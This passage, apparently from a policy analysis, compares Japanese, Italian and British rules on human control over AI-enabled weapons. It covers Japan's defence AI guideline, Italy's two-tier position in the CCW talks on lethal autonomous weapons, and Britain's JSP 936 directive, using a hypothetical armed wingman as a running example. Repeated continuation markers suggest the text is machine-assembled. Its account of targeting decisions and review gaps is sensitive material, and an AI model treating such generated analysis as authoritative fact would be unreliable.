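B-4 would matter most after a mistake. If the wingman shot down a friendly aircraft, investigators would want to know which version of the software had ranked that aircraft first and what data it had learned from. The designers would have to preserve the data and earlier versions, and would be wise to log every list the pilot saw. Before operations began, the reviewers would also expect results under B-5 from realistic combat conditions, such as jamming, bad weather and aircraft disguised as something else.

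### Software that only plans routes

If the same wingman uses AI only for navigation, the project is low-risk because the AI's output does not affect a destructive function. The pilot sends the aircraft to a point, and the software finds a path around mountains and storms. People and conventional systems do everything connected with the missiles. The project office checks the project against the seven technical requirements itself, and the guideline does not require a lawyer or an AI specialist from elsewhere in the ministry to review it.

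The classification would change if the software chose routes to bring the wingman within missile range of a particular aircraft, because it would then help determine what the wingman could attack. Adding one goal to the planning program could be enough to cause this change, which is a good reason to classify a project again whenever its aims change.

Real projects are often mixed in this way. One study of off-road ground vehicles is planned for fiscal 2026 to 2030 at a cost of about ¥8.7 billion. It uses AI for autonomous driving, which resembles route planning, but Japan's Ministry of Defense lists "attack support" among the technology's uses, along with carrying supplies and reconnaissance.

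A ¥2.5 billion study of small attack drones is a harder case. In its August 2025 evaluation of the study, Japan's Ministry of Defense describes drones that search for, identify and quickly destroy boats and light armoured vehicles around islands. One person would operate several drones. The technical goals include extracting targets and autonomously coordinating simultaneous or staggered attacks.

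Heigo Sato, a member of the outside panel that comments on the ministry's policy evaluations, questioned this study on 5 August 2025 because the text seemed to him to describe self-destructing drones. According to the minutes from Japan's Ministry of Defense, an official named Okabe replied that the research was mainly about controlling groups of drones rather than attack, and that attack drones were a later application. Sato advised the ministry to change the wording if that was so, and to prepare a substantial explanation if it did intend to buy attack drones. Okabe promised to consider the point.

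The two descriptions could lead to different treatment under the guideline. Research on keeping a swarm in formation sounds low-risk, but software that picks out targets clearly affects a destructive function. The written goals should take precedence over the official's summary because the engineers have to meet them.

### What the guideline leaves out

The swarm study may fall outside the guideline, because Japan's Ministry of Defense defines AI as machine-learning software and the evaluation of the study does not mention machine learning. Programmers can also write rules by hand for coordinating drones or choosing targets. A loitering munition that finds radars by comparing signals with a stored list may contain no machine learning. It would then never come before the reviewers, although Japan's general refusal and the law of armed conflict would still apply to it. The definition makes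 sense for B-3 and B-4, which deal with problems of learned software, but less sense for A-2, because the amount of human involvement in an attack does not depend on how someone wrote the code.

The guideline also stops applying when research and development ends. The last technical review comes before operations, and the ministry then hands risk management to the units that use the equipment. Engineers may still change learned software after that point by retraining it on new data. The Japanese appendix quotes a B-5 question on whether designers have considered the effects of retraining during operations. The official list of B-5 questions does not include it, so the ministry may have dropped it from an earlier draft and forgotten to correct the appendix. The question would have been worth keeping, because a wingman that ranked targets well at its final review could rank them differently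 a year later, after retraining.

The guideline also does not extend its reviews to finished equipment that Japan buys abroad. According to Japan's Ministry of Defense, another official told Sato at the August 2025 meeting that Japan might eventually adopt a foreign wingman instead of its own. The guideline does not mention equipment that Japan develops jointly with other countries either, such as the GCAP fighter.

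For projects that had already started in June 2025, the ministry promised only to consider "individual responses" in light of their progress. This exception covers a good deal of current work. The summary from Japan's Ministry of Defense illustrates the guideline with four projects:

| Project | Japanese fiscal years (April to March) |
|---|---|
| Long-endurance uncrewed submarine | 2019–2024 |
| AI for uncrewed aircraft | 2022–2027 |
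| Uncrewed combat-support vessel | 2024–2030 |
| Uncrewed ground vehicles | 2025–2027 |

When the guideline appeared, the submarine project had finished and the aircraft and vessel projects were under way. The aircraft project is the most relevant to a wingman. If its software is reused in later aircraft, reviewers may have to assess design choices and training data that predate B-4's documentation requirement.

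Japan's actual wingman project is newer, with concept design due to begin in fiscal 2026. The Ministry of Defense's August 2025 evaluation calls for highly autonomous situational awareness and decision-making to keep the fighter pilot's workload low. It does not mention the guideline, but the evaluation is a separate procedure under rules from 2015, so the omission does not show that the ministry skipped the legal and policy review. The guideline applies in principle to projects that build prototypes, which come after concept design. The ministry could hold the review before the concept work or wait until it orders a prototype. Reviewing before the concept work would be better, because the concept will largely determine which decisions the pilot makes and which the software makes.

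A-2 may change. Japan's Ministry of Defense says that A-2 reflects Japan's "current policy stance" and that it will consider revising the requirement if international discussions produce new ideas that Japan wants to adopt. A revision could tighten or loosen the requirement. A-1 is less likely to change because it rests on law that the ministry cannot rewrite. The ministry also has a reason to revisit the guideline's text, because its definition of AI comes from the ministry's 2024 strategy, which the *Defense AI Vision* replaced in November 2026.

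### Officials reviewing officials

The Japan Times identified two weaknesses in the reviews. Officials screen their own ministry's projects, which makes it hard to be objective. The reviews also depend on how much companies disclose about AI data they regard as intellectual property.

The ministry's diagrams support the first criticism. They show government staff as both the reviewers and the reviewed in the legal and technical reviews. Private experts appear only in the technical review, where officials hear their advice but do not have to follow it. The legal review body, which applies A-2, the least precisely worded requirement, has no provision for hearing outsiders. Its members also work for a ministry that wants the projects to succeed. Jiji Press reported that in September 2026 the ministry called for the greatest possible use of AI with humans still involved.

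Some of this is hard to avoid, because weapon designs are secret and reviewers need to see them. Internal reviewers can also be strict, particularly if they work in a different office from the one running the project and will share the blame for an accident. But they need enough expertise to challenge the engineers. Hinata-Yamaguchi describes the ministry's AI offices as small and many of their projects as at an early stage, and he doubts that the armed forces can recruit enough IT specialists. The ministry may therefore have to draw its reviewers from the same few people it needs to run its projects.

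B-4 partly addresses disclosure. A company that will not explain its data and algorithms cannot show that its system can be verified, and the ministry, as the customer, can withhold approval of the design. But the guideline does not explicitly empower reviewers to demand a company's data. The problem is worse when a contractor builds on another firm's model, because the contractor may not know what data went into it. The ministry also has a reason not to press companies too hard, since one of its aims is to persuade hesitant ones to take part.

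Outsiders can scrutinise these projects without the ministry publishing the designs. The panel Sato sits on discusses new weapons research with officials, and the ministry publishes the minutes with each speaker's name. His question about the attack drones revealed that the official's account of the research's purpose differed from what the ministry had written. The guideline does not provide for a similar exchange about A-2 or require the ministry to publish the outcome of any review.

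## Italy's case for banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest

Italy wants states to ban autonomous weapons that no one could use in compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL) and to regulate the others. Japan's refusal, by contrast, depends on how far humans are involved in a weapon. Italy also wants humans to keep control of the weapons it would allow. It says the right amount of control depends on the weapon and the situation, and its 2026 statements set no minimum.

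### The two tiers

Italy supports banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others, which diplomats call the two-tier approach, according to *Ambassador Leonardo Bencini's statement* from the Permanent Mission of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament. Under Italy's 2025 submission to the United Nations, lethal autonomous weapons systems that states cannot develop and use in accordance with international humanitarian law would be automatically illegal. States would regulate systems that make their own decisions in the critical functions but can fully comply with the law.

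The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's running draft of possible rules, shows what the ban might cover. It would forbid using LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate or that cause unnecessary suffering. It would also forbid using any LAWS in circumstances where nobody can anticipate and limit its effects. Suppose a wingman's software reliably distinguishes bombers from airliners over open sea but not near a busy airport. A force could own the wingman and use it at sea, but would break this second rule by sending it to the airport.

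A ban of this kind adds little to the law states must already follow. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) makes this criticism of the draft's prohibitions, and asks for specific bans on systems that target people and on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. Italy comes close to conceding the point when it calls such weapons illegal "ipso facto", since that means they are already illegal without a new rule. States can accept such a ban without giving up anything they may lawfully use, but they will disagree about which weapons can comply, and the state that owns a weapon will usually be the first to judge it.

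Italy is more cautious about banning the manufacture of weapons than about banning their use. In *Section III* (2026), a statement from the March 2026 session, the Permanent Mission of Italy objected that the draft's wording on manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling and training was unclear and might constrain technological research. It also wanted the text to acknowledge that nobody can foresee every effect of an attack, particularly effects with outside causes. The worry about research is reasonable, because engineers often have to build and test something before they know whether it can comply. But it is slightly inconsistent with Italy's submission to the United Nations, which applies the legal test to development as well as use.

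For the weapons it would regulate, Italy wants human control throughout the life cycle, which its submission divides into design, development, production, deployment and use. Control during design matters because the engineers who decide what an uncrewed wingman does when its link fails are deciding part of an attack that may happen ten years later, when the pilot can no longer make that decision. The danger is that a government could count the engineers' choices as human control and require very little of the pilot.

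### Why a pilot who selects the target changes the category

Italy counts a weapon as a LAWS if, once switched on, it can identify, select and engage targets "without further human intervention". The Permanent Mission of Italy's *Section I* (2026) gives this definition and adds that it implies autonomy in all three critical functions. Six months earlier, the mission's *Section I* (2025) said the definition implied artificial intelligence in all three. "Autonomy" is the better word because it also covers munitions that find their targets without machine learning.

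Under Italy's definition, a system is not a LAWS if a human performs any one of the three functions. Suppose a wingman detects three hostile aircraft, labels them and shows them to the pilot. The pilot picks one, and the wingman works out the approach and launches the missile. This wingman is not a LAWS, however sophisticated its software, because the pilot chose the target. Nor is a missile that homes by itself on an aircraft the pilot chose.

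Under the GGE's draft, a system can still be a LAWS if a person sets the parameters of its target, and Italy welcomed that provision. A loitering munition that searches an area for enemy radars is therefore a LAWS, even though an officer chose the area and the type of target. This makes Italy's category close to the broad one in Japan's 2024 working paper, whose definition also contains the word "further". Neither government wants to ban every weapon in its category.

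A wingman whose pilot selects each target would be subject to the general law of armed conflict, but not to the special rules that Italy wants for LAWS, such as limits on how long and how far a system may operate. Whether those rules apply therefore depends on what counts as selecting a target. If software puts one aircraft at the top of a list and the pilot has two seconds to accept it, the pilot has arguably only approved the software's selection. Italy's delegation acknowledged in September 2025 that states seemed to attach different meanings to the critical functions, especially selection, and offered to work towards a common understanding.

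In August 2026, the chair suggested adding the word "specific" to a clause in his July draft report to make it clearer. With that addition, a system would not be a LAWS if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack determined "the specific target or specific group of targets". Italy endorsed the clause because it limited the rules to cases where human operators do not help define the target, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026).

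The chair had deliberately chosen "specific group of targets" over "group of specific targets", because the second phrase would treat each member of the group as an individual target. A pilot could therefore order an attack on a formation of six bombers and let the software decide which missile goes to which bomber, without making the wingman a LAWS. An order to attack any bomber that enters an area in the next ten minutes looks more like setting parameters, so the wingman would be a LAWS. Other orders fall in between, such as an order to attack the bombers that took off from a certain base that morning.

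Brazil raised a different problem the next day, according to another United Nations transcript. Its delegate feared that states would use the clause to exempt a weapon simply because someone had named a target, even if the operators knew nothing about the circumstances of the attack. For example, a pilot might assign a wingman one hostile transport aircraft and then lose the link, and the wingman might catch the aircraft above a city forty minutes later. The pilot would have determined the specific target but could not have weighed the danger to the people below. Brazil wanted the clause to refer to the circumstances of the engagement as well. That seems right, because part of the purpose of having a human choose the target is to have the human consider what is around it.

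### Lethal weapons used against objects

Italy holds that a system counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) only if it is capable of causing death. A system with that capability remains a LAWS even when a force uses it only to damage objects or cause injury. The Italian delegation calls such a system "lethal by nature".

A category that doesn't depend on the target makes sense for a combat aircraft. A wingman that shoots down an uncrewed aircraft kills nobody, but the same missile and software could kill a bomber's crew an hour later. If the category depended on the target, the wingman would move in and out of it during a single flight, and a government could avoid the rules by declaring that it meant to attack only equipment.

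But Italy presents its wording mainly as a compromise. In August 2026 France argued against defining lethality at all, saying that IHL contains no such definition, while the United States wanted the words "with lethal force" in the description of LAWS. Italy's wording keeps lethality as a property of the weapon without requiring proof of what a particular attack was meant to do.

It also creates a difficulty for automatic defences against missiles and drones. These fire at objects, but many of them could kill a person. In September 2025 Italy wanted to delete the draft's reference to damaging or destroying objects, to resolve doubts about whether such defences were LAWS. By March 2026 it had stopped pressing for this. It welcomed a text that mentioned damage to objects, and suggested that states wait to exclude specific weapons until they negotiated the instrument itself.

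Italy waited because states still disagreed about lethality, and postponing the details would let them agree on a general description first. This is a sensible negotiating tactic, since every state has some system it would like to exempt, and a debate about exemptions could have used up the whole session. But designers still can't tell whether Italy would count a wingman that automatically fires small interceptors at incoming missiles as a LAWS, because that depends on a list nobody has written.

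### Human control that depends on the context

Italy has taken part in the debate on autonomous weapons since 2013 and describes its aim as "ensuring the primacy of the human element" (Permanent Mission of Italy, *Italy's Participation in the Opening of the First 2026 Session*, 2026). In legal texts, it prefers to call this "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

In 2025 Italy and ten other European states submitted a working paper on the "human element" (CCW/GGE.1/2025/WP.4) to the GGE. *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025), a list kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, names the others as Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. *Italy's Participation in the Second 2025 Session* (2025), by Italy's Permanent Mission, mentions the paper in connection with human control throughout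 the life cycle. Japan and the United Kingdom, Italy's GCAP partners, did not sponsor it and instead submitted draft articles to the GGE with the United States and eight other countries.

The European paper followed earlier proposals. Norway told the GGE that in 2024 it, Italy and five other states submitted elements of an instrument based on the two tiers. *CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.7* (2022), from seven states that later sponsored the 2025 paper but not Italy, proposed that states renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control" and outside a responsible chain of command. It also proposed that they retain appropriate human control over other autonomous weapons throughout their life cycle. Japan's refusal is close to the first of these commitments, and Italy's current position is close to the second.

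A commander exercises judgement in deciding whether an attack would be lawful, and control is whatever makes the weapon act on that decision, such as a launch command or a boundary that the software will not cross. Switzerland's delegate argued in September 2026 that control must give human judgement a practical effect on how the system operates. For example, a commander may judge correctly that a weapon should stay away from a port, but that judgement has no effect if the weapon cannot recognise the port.

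"Context-appropriate" means that both the amount and the timing of control can vary. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked in 2025 whether IHL always requires direct control while a system selects and engages a target, or whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects anything. The factors under discussion by September 2026 included the operational context, the abilities and limitations of the people involved, and the characteristics of the weapon. Over an empty stretch of ocean, a boundary and a time limit might be enough, but under an airline route a pilot might have to look at every target.

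Italy accepts indirect control. In August 2026 the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", after some delegations had found it ambiguous to put "human" directly before "control". Italy preferred the earlier wording but agreed to the change, which it understood as a way to allow for indirect control. Its agreement was conditional on a second sentence, which allows people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they have determined that the attack will comply with IHL.

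The measures that Italy supported in 2026 give a better idea of what it means by control than the phrase does. For an armed wingman they would work roughly like this:

- **A chain of command.** A human assesses the legal effects of how the wingman identifies, selects and engages targets, taking the operational context into account. Someone in the chain is responsible for the result.
- **Limits on the mission.** The people responsible restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of the operation, so that they can anticipate and control its effects.
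- **No rewriting of the mission.** The wingman cannot significantly change the parameters that people gave it unless a human intervenes. Italy says this limits "strong AI", by which it means systems that keep learning after activation and alter their own instructions. It fears that they would attack targets nobody intended.
- **A way to stop it.** The wingman has an automatic or manual means of deactivation.

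An officer could satisfy all the rules before take-off except the one against rewriting the mission, which requires a person to act after launch only if the mission needs to change. The Japanese government wants similar limits on targets, time and area, so the two countries are closer on these practical measures than their general statements suggest.

### Two deletions in March 2026

Italy said in March 2026 that the draft's paragraph on context-appropriate human judgement and control was "of utmost importance" to it. In the same session, it agreed to remove the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from two other parts of the draft.

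The chair had taken the phrase out of the section on existing IHL. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, he did so because this section restates obligations states already have, while the phrase belonged with obligations specific to LAWS. A general clause replaced it, stating that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect civilians and combatants where no treaty covers a case. In the Permanent Mission of Italy's *Section II* (2026), the delegation repeated that it fully supported the concept but agreed that it made sense to explain it in one place.

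Moving the phrase solved the problem but had a legal drawback. While the phrase was listed among existing obligations, a reader could conclude that IHL already requires human control. In September 2026, Turkey and the United States both denied that human control is a requirement of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. Moving the phrase makes their position slightly easier to defend. Italy did not concede the argument, however, because the remaining paragraph still described human judgement and control as necessary for complying with IHL.

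The other deletion concerned reviews of modified weapons. Italy said in its Permanent Mission's *Section IV* (2026) that it could accept this deletion because Article 36 already applies when a state assesses new weapons or significant modifications. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances.

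The two deletions matter more together than separately because an Article 36 reviewer checks what the law prohibits. If existing law does not require human control, the reviewer has no separate duty to check whether a modified weapon still allows enough of it. Elsewhere, the draft said only that states "should" ensure human judgement and control across the life cycle.

### Weapons reviews and Italian law

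Article 36 binds Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom whatever happens in Geneva. It does not prescribe a procedure or require states to publish their findings. Italy's March statement on weapons reviews refers to the article but does not describe who carries out Italy's reviews or what questions they ask. Japan's defence ministry has published its reviewers' questions and the stages at which they ask them, so outsiders can at least see where the Japanese test is vague.

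General AI laws do not supply the missing detail. The European Union's AI Act, which applies in Italy, exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Italy's AI law, passed in 2025, excludes the defence activities of the armed forces. The defence ministry or the reviewers themselves would therefore have to write an Italian version of the question in Japan's Requirement A-2, which is whether a project keeps an appropriate level of human judgement.

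Italy's diplomats have been more specific about testing and training. They proposed that tests of LAWS reflect "actual battlefield conditions", which they considered clearer than the draft's word "realistic". The draft asked states to train both human operators and those in the responsible chain of command. Italy thought that mentioning a "human operator" separately could be misinterpreted, and preferred to refer to all personnel in the chain of command and control. Either wording would cover an officer on the ground who approves a wingman's area of operation but never touches its controls. Italy also proposed that states developing such weapons consider the risks of cyber-attacks, theft by terrorist groups and proliferation.

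Italy's position is stricter than Japan's guideline on changes made after a system enters operation. The Japanese reviews end before that point, while Italy supports reviewing any later modification that significantly affects how a LAWS identifies, selects or engages targets. Under the Italian approach, retraining a wingman's target-ranking software after delivery could therefore require a review, but only if the wingman was a LAWS or the retraining was significant enough to trigger Article 36.

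### How much control is enough?

The strongest criticism of Italy's position is that "context-appropriate" does not specify how much control is too little, so a government can declare almost any arrangement appropriate to its context. Human Rights Watch, which is willing to use Italy's preferred term, wants an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack context-appropriate human judgement and control. Such a ban would at least force states to say which systems those are. Sweden, which supports the phrase, reminded the GGE that it was already a compromise for states that had wanted "meaningful human control".

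In September 2026, Ireland made the criticism more precise, arguing that a judgement made once, before activation, becomes less meaningful the longer a system operates by itself. It therefore proposed that people remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system", though it did not ask for constant supervision. Italy spoke later in the same meeting and did not take up this proposal.

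Italy relies on practical measures instead of a fixed threshold, and there is a good argument for this. A rule that a person must approve every shot would prohibit automatic defences that have to react in seconds, yet a pilot could satisfy it by pressing a button without looking. A standard that depends on context can require more than a button press near civilians and less elsewhere.

But Italy supported removing one of the few quantifiable measures the draft had included, a limit on the number of engagements a system may undertake autonomously. Italy argued that the limit would not be an effective control and could lead to a proliferation of systems, presumably because a force limited to, for example, two attacks per drone would buy more drones. Ireland and Portugal wanted to keep the limit, as did the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which could not see how a system with unlimited engagements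 would be lawful.

Italy has a point about drones that carry only one or two missiles, since their payload already limits how many attacks they can make. Its argument is weaker for an aircraft that can return to base, rearm and continue under the same authorisation, or for a large group of drones under one order. A cap on the number of attacks would not help a commander judge whether any single attack was lawful, but it would require the software to return to a human after a known number of attacks. The limits Italy does support could have the same effect if states agreed on figures for them. Without figures, one air force could authorise a wingman for ten minutes over an empty sea and another for six hours over a coastline, and both could call their control appropriate to the context.

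## Britain's position on human involvement in weapons

Britain, like Italy, wants human control over weapons to vary with the circumstances. It refuses to develop weapons that attack without suitable human involvement, but accepts that a person can be suitably involved by setting a weapon's limits beforehand. The government has declined to define an autonomous weapon, although it had already sponsored a text with Japan that describes one.

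### What the 2022 policy rules out

The UK Ministry of Defence sets out British policy mainly in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a paper on AI across the armed forces. The ministry allows AI in weapons but requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". That involvement can be live supervision or control through "the setting of a system's operational parameters". An officer who confines a loitering munition to one area and one type of radar has therefore exercised control under this policy, provided those limits suit the circumstances.

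In an annex on LAWS, the ministry states that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. It also opposes the creation and use of systems that lack "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". On paper this goes further than Japan's refusal, which covers only weapons that operate completely without human involvement. A weapon that needed only a trivial action from its operator before launch might fall outside Japan's wording, but the British ministry could still reject it because the operator did too little for the context.

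Britain also takes a firmer legal position than Japan. Japan's government says only that such weapons may not yet be able to comply with IHL. The British ministry holds that their use could not satisfy the fundamental principles of IHL, and it makes no allowance for better technology. But both refusals are government policy, and neither country has written its refusal into law.

The ministry judges most other questions case by case. It has no general rule on whether a person must approve each target, how many targets one approval may cover, or whether an armed aircraft needs a working link to its pilot. By default, it prefers to team people with machines, and it does not believe that a more autonomous system is necessarily more capable.

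### Why Britain sets no single level of control

The ministry's best example is a warship under attack by hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. A missile at that speed covers 100 kilometres in about a minute, and the ship may not detect it until it is much closer than that. If several arrive together, a crew that has to confirm each one could lose the ship. The ministry therefore wants to be able to use defences that fire faster than a person can react.

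The UK Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) accepts that fighting at sea or high-speed air defence might justify more autonomy than a complex urban environment would. A single level of control for every setting would either allow too much autonomy in a city or restrict a ship's defences so much that the ship could be sunk.

The ministry also counts as human involvement every point at which qualified people use their judgement to direct or limit a system, from testing and training, through firing, to investigations after an attack. People have time to think during much of this work. For example, if engineers discover that a missile's seeker cannot reliably distinguish ferries from landing craft, and a commander then keeps the missile away from the ferry route, they have probably done more to protect the passengers than an operator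 could with four seconds to study a blurred image.

Limits set early in a project also risk being arbitrary and lagging behind the technology, as the UK Ministry of Defence warned in 2022. The ministry could add that published limits help an enemy. If Britain announced that its wingmen would never fire without a live link, an opponent would know that jamming the link would stop them from firing.

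This is a convincing case against setting one level of control for every weapon, but a much weaker one against setting any fixed levels. The ministry could require a pilot to approve each attack on a crewed aircraft and still leave missile defence automatic. The government already has one fixed rule, as it promises human political control of Britain's nuclear weapons "at all times", whatever AI it uses in its strategic systems.

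### From policy to procedure

In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence turned its principles into instructions for staff in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The directive applies to projects from before the concept stage until disposal, whereas Japan's guideline stops applying when research and development ends. The British ministry also describes AI more broadly, including expert systems and swarming algorithms as well as machine learning. A swarm that follows hand-written rules might not need review in Japan but probably would in Britain.

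The UK Ministry of Defence declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. It argues that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it much more likely that engineers and commanders can make a concept acceptable by changing the system or how forces use it. Japanese reviewers, by contrast, can cancel a project because of its concept alone.

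For every agreed context of use, British project teams must state where humans are involved and who is accountable. They must re-examine the controls if the context changes. They must also analyse how people and software divide the work in all modes and at all levels of autonomy. If a wingman had an unsupervised mode for when its link was lost, the team would therefore have to analyse that mode, even if the Royal Air Force never intended to switch it on.

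AI that contributes to "kinetic effects", which include missile strikes, gets special attention. The team rates each use of AI for ethical risk, and the rating determines who must approve it:

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A body with oversight across defence, such as the investment approvals committee |
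| Moderate or minor | The part of the ministry or armed forces responsible for the project |

The rating measures the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. This is a weakness because a team that trusts its safeguards too much could give an armed drone a modest rating, and the decision would then not reach senior officials. The ministry describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. It says teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

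The directive also covers AI that Britain shares with other countries. Before British forces use foreign AI, a responsible official "must" be satisfied that it meets the 2022 policy. When Britain supplies AI to a partner, the official "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner will use it in line with that policy. The ministry treats "must" as compulsory and "should" as recommended practice. Target-ranking software from Leonardo or a Japanese company would therefore need a British check before the Royal Air Force used it. Britain could be less certain about what Italy or Japan would do with British software.

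### Statements in 2025 and 2026

Britain has since said little to make its position more precise. The United Kingdom's November *Working paper* (2025) supports using the GGE's running draft for further talks but proposes no threshold for human control.

In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to staff dated 10 June 2026, John Healey, then defence secretary, and his senior colleagues wrote that Britain must adopt AI faster than its adversaries. They announced a task force whose work includes swarms of uncrewed systems that use AI. The letter calls for responsible and ethical use, but makes no specific commitment on human involvement in weapons. It promises a new strategic approach and further work on the ministry's legal and ethical framework, so the 2022 policy may change while the GCAP partners settle the fighter's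 requirements.

On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) shows that he was talking about the most advanced AI models, particularly AI that could improve itself without human direction. He did not mention weapons. He proposed, among other safeguards, that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Applied to weapons, that would be stricter than the 2022 policy, which accepts preset limits without live supervision. But nothing in the announcement suggests that he meant to change defence policy.

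### The draft articles that Britain shares with Japan

Japan and the United Kingdom had already agreed a more detailed text, the *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which they submitted to the GGE in March 2023 with Australia, Canada, South Korea and the United States (CCW/GGE.1/2023/WP.4/Rev.1). Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had joined as sponsors by 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's list. Like Japan's 2024 working paper, the articles cover the broad category of lethal weapons that, once activated, can perform all three critical functions without an operator intervening again.

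Under Article 1, states must not design such a weapon to:

- target civilians or civilian objects, or spread terror among civilians;
- carry out attacks that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm;
- carry out attacks for which the commanders and operators using it would not be responsible.

The word "invariably" makes the ban on excessive harm very narrow. A weapon that caused excessive harm in nine attacks out of ten would not break it, although many of those attacks would be unlawful. The ban on attacks without responsibility comes closest to Japan's refusal, because there may be nobody answerable for a weapon that acts completely without humans. But a state could try to comply with this ban just by naming a responsible officer.

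States may develop other autonomous weapons only if people can anticipate and control their effects as far as distinction and proportionality require. The sponsors want rigorous tests and legal reviews. Developers also have to consider self-destruct mechanisms, measures against automation bias, and limits on targets, area and duration, but need not include them all.

The articles on use mostly cover what commanders must know and decide. A commander must intend to strike "specific or potential targets" that are military objectives, or to deny the enemy access to a location that is itself a military objective. The word "potential" allows a commander to authorise a wingman to attack hostile bombers in an area without knowing which bombers will arrive. The wingman must then be reliable enough to direct its missiles at those bombers and not at an airliner.

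A commander must not order an attack if they expect it to cause excessive civilian harm. To judge this, they should consider who may be in the area while the weapon is operating, how many lawful targets are there, and how well the software identifies those targets. They also need to assess which precautions are feasible, such as changing the time or place, giving a warning, or monitoring the weapon. Since monitoring is only one possible precaution, the articles do not require a permanent link to the weapon.

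Article 2 gives investigators a more definite standard to check. People who rely on software to identify, select or engage a target must act in good faith and with due diligence. Whether their reliance is lawful may depend on how well they expect the software to perform, what alternatives they have, and how urgent the situation is. For example, a pilot with ten minutes and a second sensor would have less excuse for trusting the software's wrong identification of a target than a ship's crew with ten seconds.

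For accountability, states should use these weapons only within a responsible chain of human command, with ways to report and investigate possible violations. They should also provide understandable controls, training and rules of engagement. But the draft does not require a person to approve each individual target, and under Article 7 it creates no new legal obligation.

Italy did not help write the articles and had not joined the sponsors by 2025. This does not show that it objects to the contents, since it supports similar limits on targets, area and duration, and the annexes repeat principles that CCW members, including Italy, had already endorsed. Still, if the GCAP partners took the articles as a starting point, Italy would be working from a text that Britain and Japan had negotiated without it.

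### The definition that the government rejected

British parliamentarians have complained for years about the lack of a usable definition of autonomous weapons. In 2018 a House of Lords committee urged the government to align its definition with other countries'. It warned that Britain could otherwise find itself "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory", Army Technology reported.

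In December 2023, another Lords committee called on the government to turn "ambitious, safe and responsible" into practical measures, according to the UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. It also argued that Britain could not make meaningful policy or take a full part in international talks without an operational definition of autonomous weapons. Its proposed definition of fully autonomous weapons was almost identical to the description in the draft articles that Britain had sponsored earlier that year.

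The government rejected the proposal in February 2024. The Ministry of Defence feared that others would use any official definition as the starting point for a ban, and that a ban would threaten British defence while Russia was fighting in Ukraine and other potential adversaries were becoming more aggressive. It expected adversaries to press for legal limits on others while ignoring them in their own weapons programmes. It also objected that the definition depends on what a weapon could do, regardless of the controls people place on it. A wingman whose unsupervised mode was permanently locked might still count as fully autonomous.

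The point about locked modes is fair, and the committee could have addressed it by defining weapons as their users configure them. The fear of a ban is a weaker reason to refuse any definition. A government can define a category without banning everything in it, as the draft articles do, and the ministry conceded that the committee was not using its definition to seek such a ban. In the same response, the ministry cited the draft articles as evidence of Britain's work towards international agreement. Their sponsors had adopted the description only for that text, so Britain can use it in Geneva without accepting it at home. This may be legally consistent, but it does not help British engineers who need to know what the policy covers.

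The committee also asked the government to show Parliament that it could review weapons that keep learning after deployment, and to set thresholds for when a new review is needed. The ministry replied that it repeats its reviews as a system develops, and that another would be appropriate if an update materially changed the weapon. It set no threshold, so it is unclear whether retraining a wingman's target-ranking software would count as a material change.

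Lord Lisvane, who had chaired the committee, opened a debate on its report on 19 April 2024 (Hansard, 2024). Computer Weekly reported that some members of the Lords argued for much more caution, while others wanted less restraint so that Britain could get ahead of its adversaries.

The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledged in 2022 that the outside advisers on its AI Ethics Advisory Panel had not been involved in writing its policy on autonomous weapons. When the Lords committee asked for the panel's remit to include such weapons, the ministry answered that the existing terms already allowed this, and promised to publish the panel's minutes. One of the panel's members in 2022 was Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* later criticised Britain for repeatedly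 calling the CCW its preferred forum but not joining 42 states in declaring the draft rules there ready for negotiation.

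## What each government's wording allows in four ways of sharing the decision to fire

None of the three governments has published a decision on a particular armed wingman, so this section applies their wording to the same attack to show how they differ in practice. The four cases below are invented and do not describe functions that GIGO or Edgewing has announced. In each, a war is under way, hostile bombers are lawful targets, and a pilot in a crewed fighter directs a wingman that carries two air-to-air missiles.

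1. **Approval of each shot.** The wingman finds a bomber and labels it hostile. The pilot looks at the track and orders the wingman to fire at that aircraft.
2. **Approval of a class.** The pilot approves attacks on hostile bombers inside a square 40 km on each side for the next ten minutes. The wingman chooses which bombers to attack and fires.
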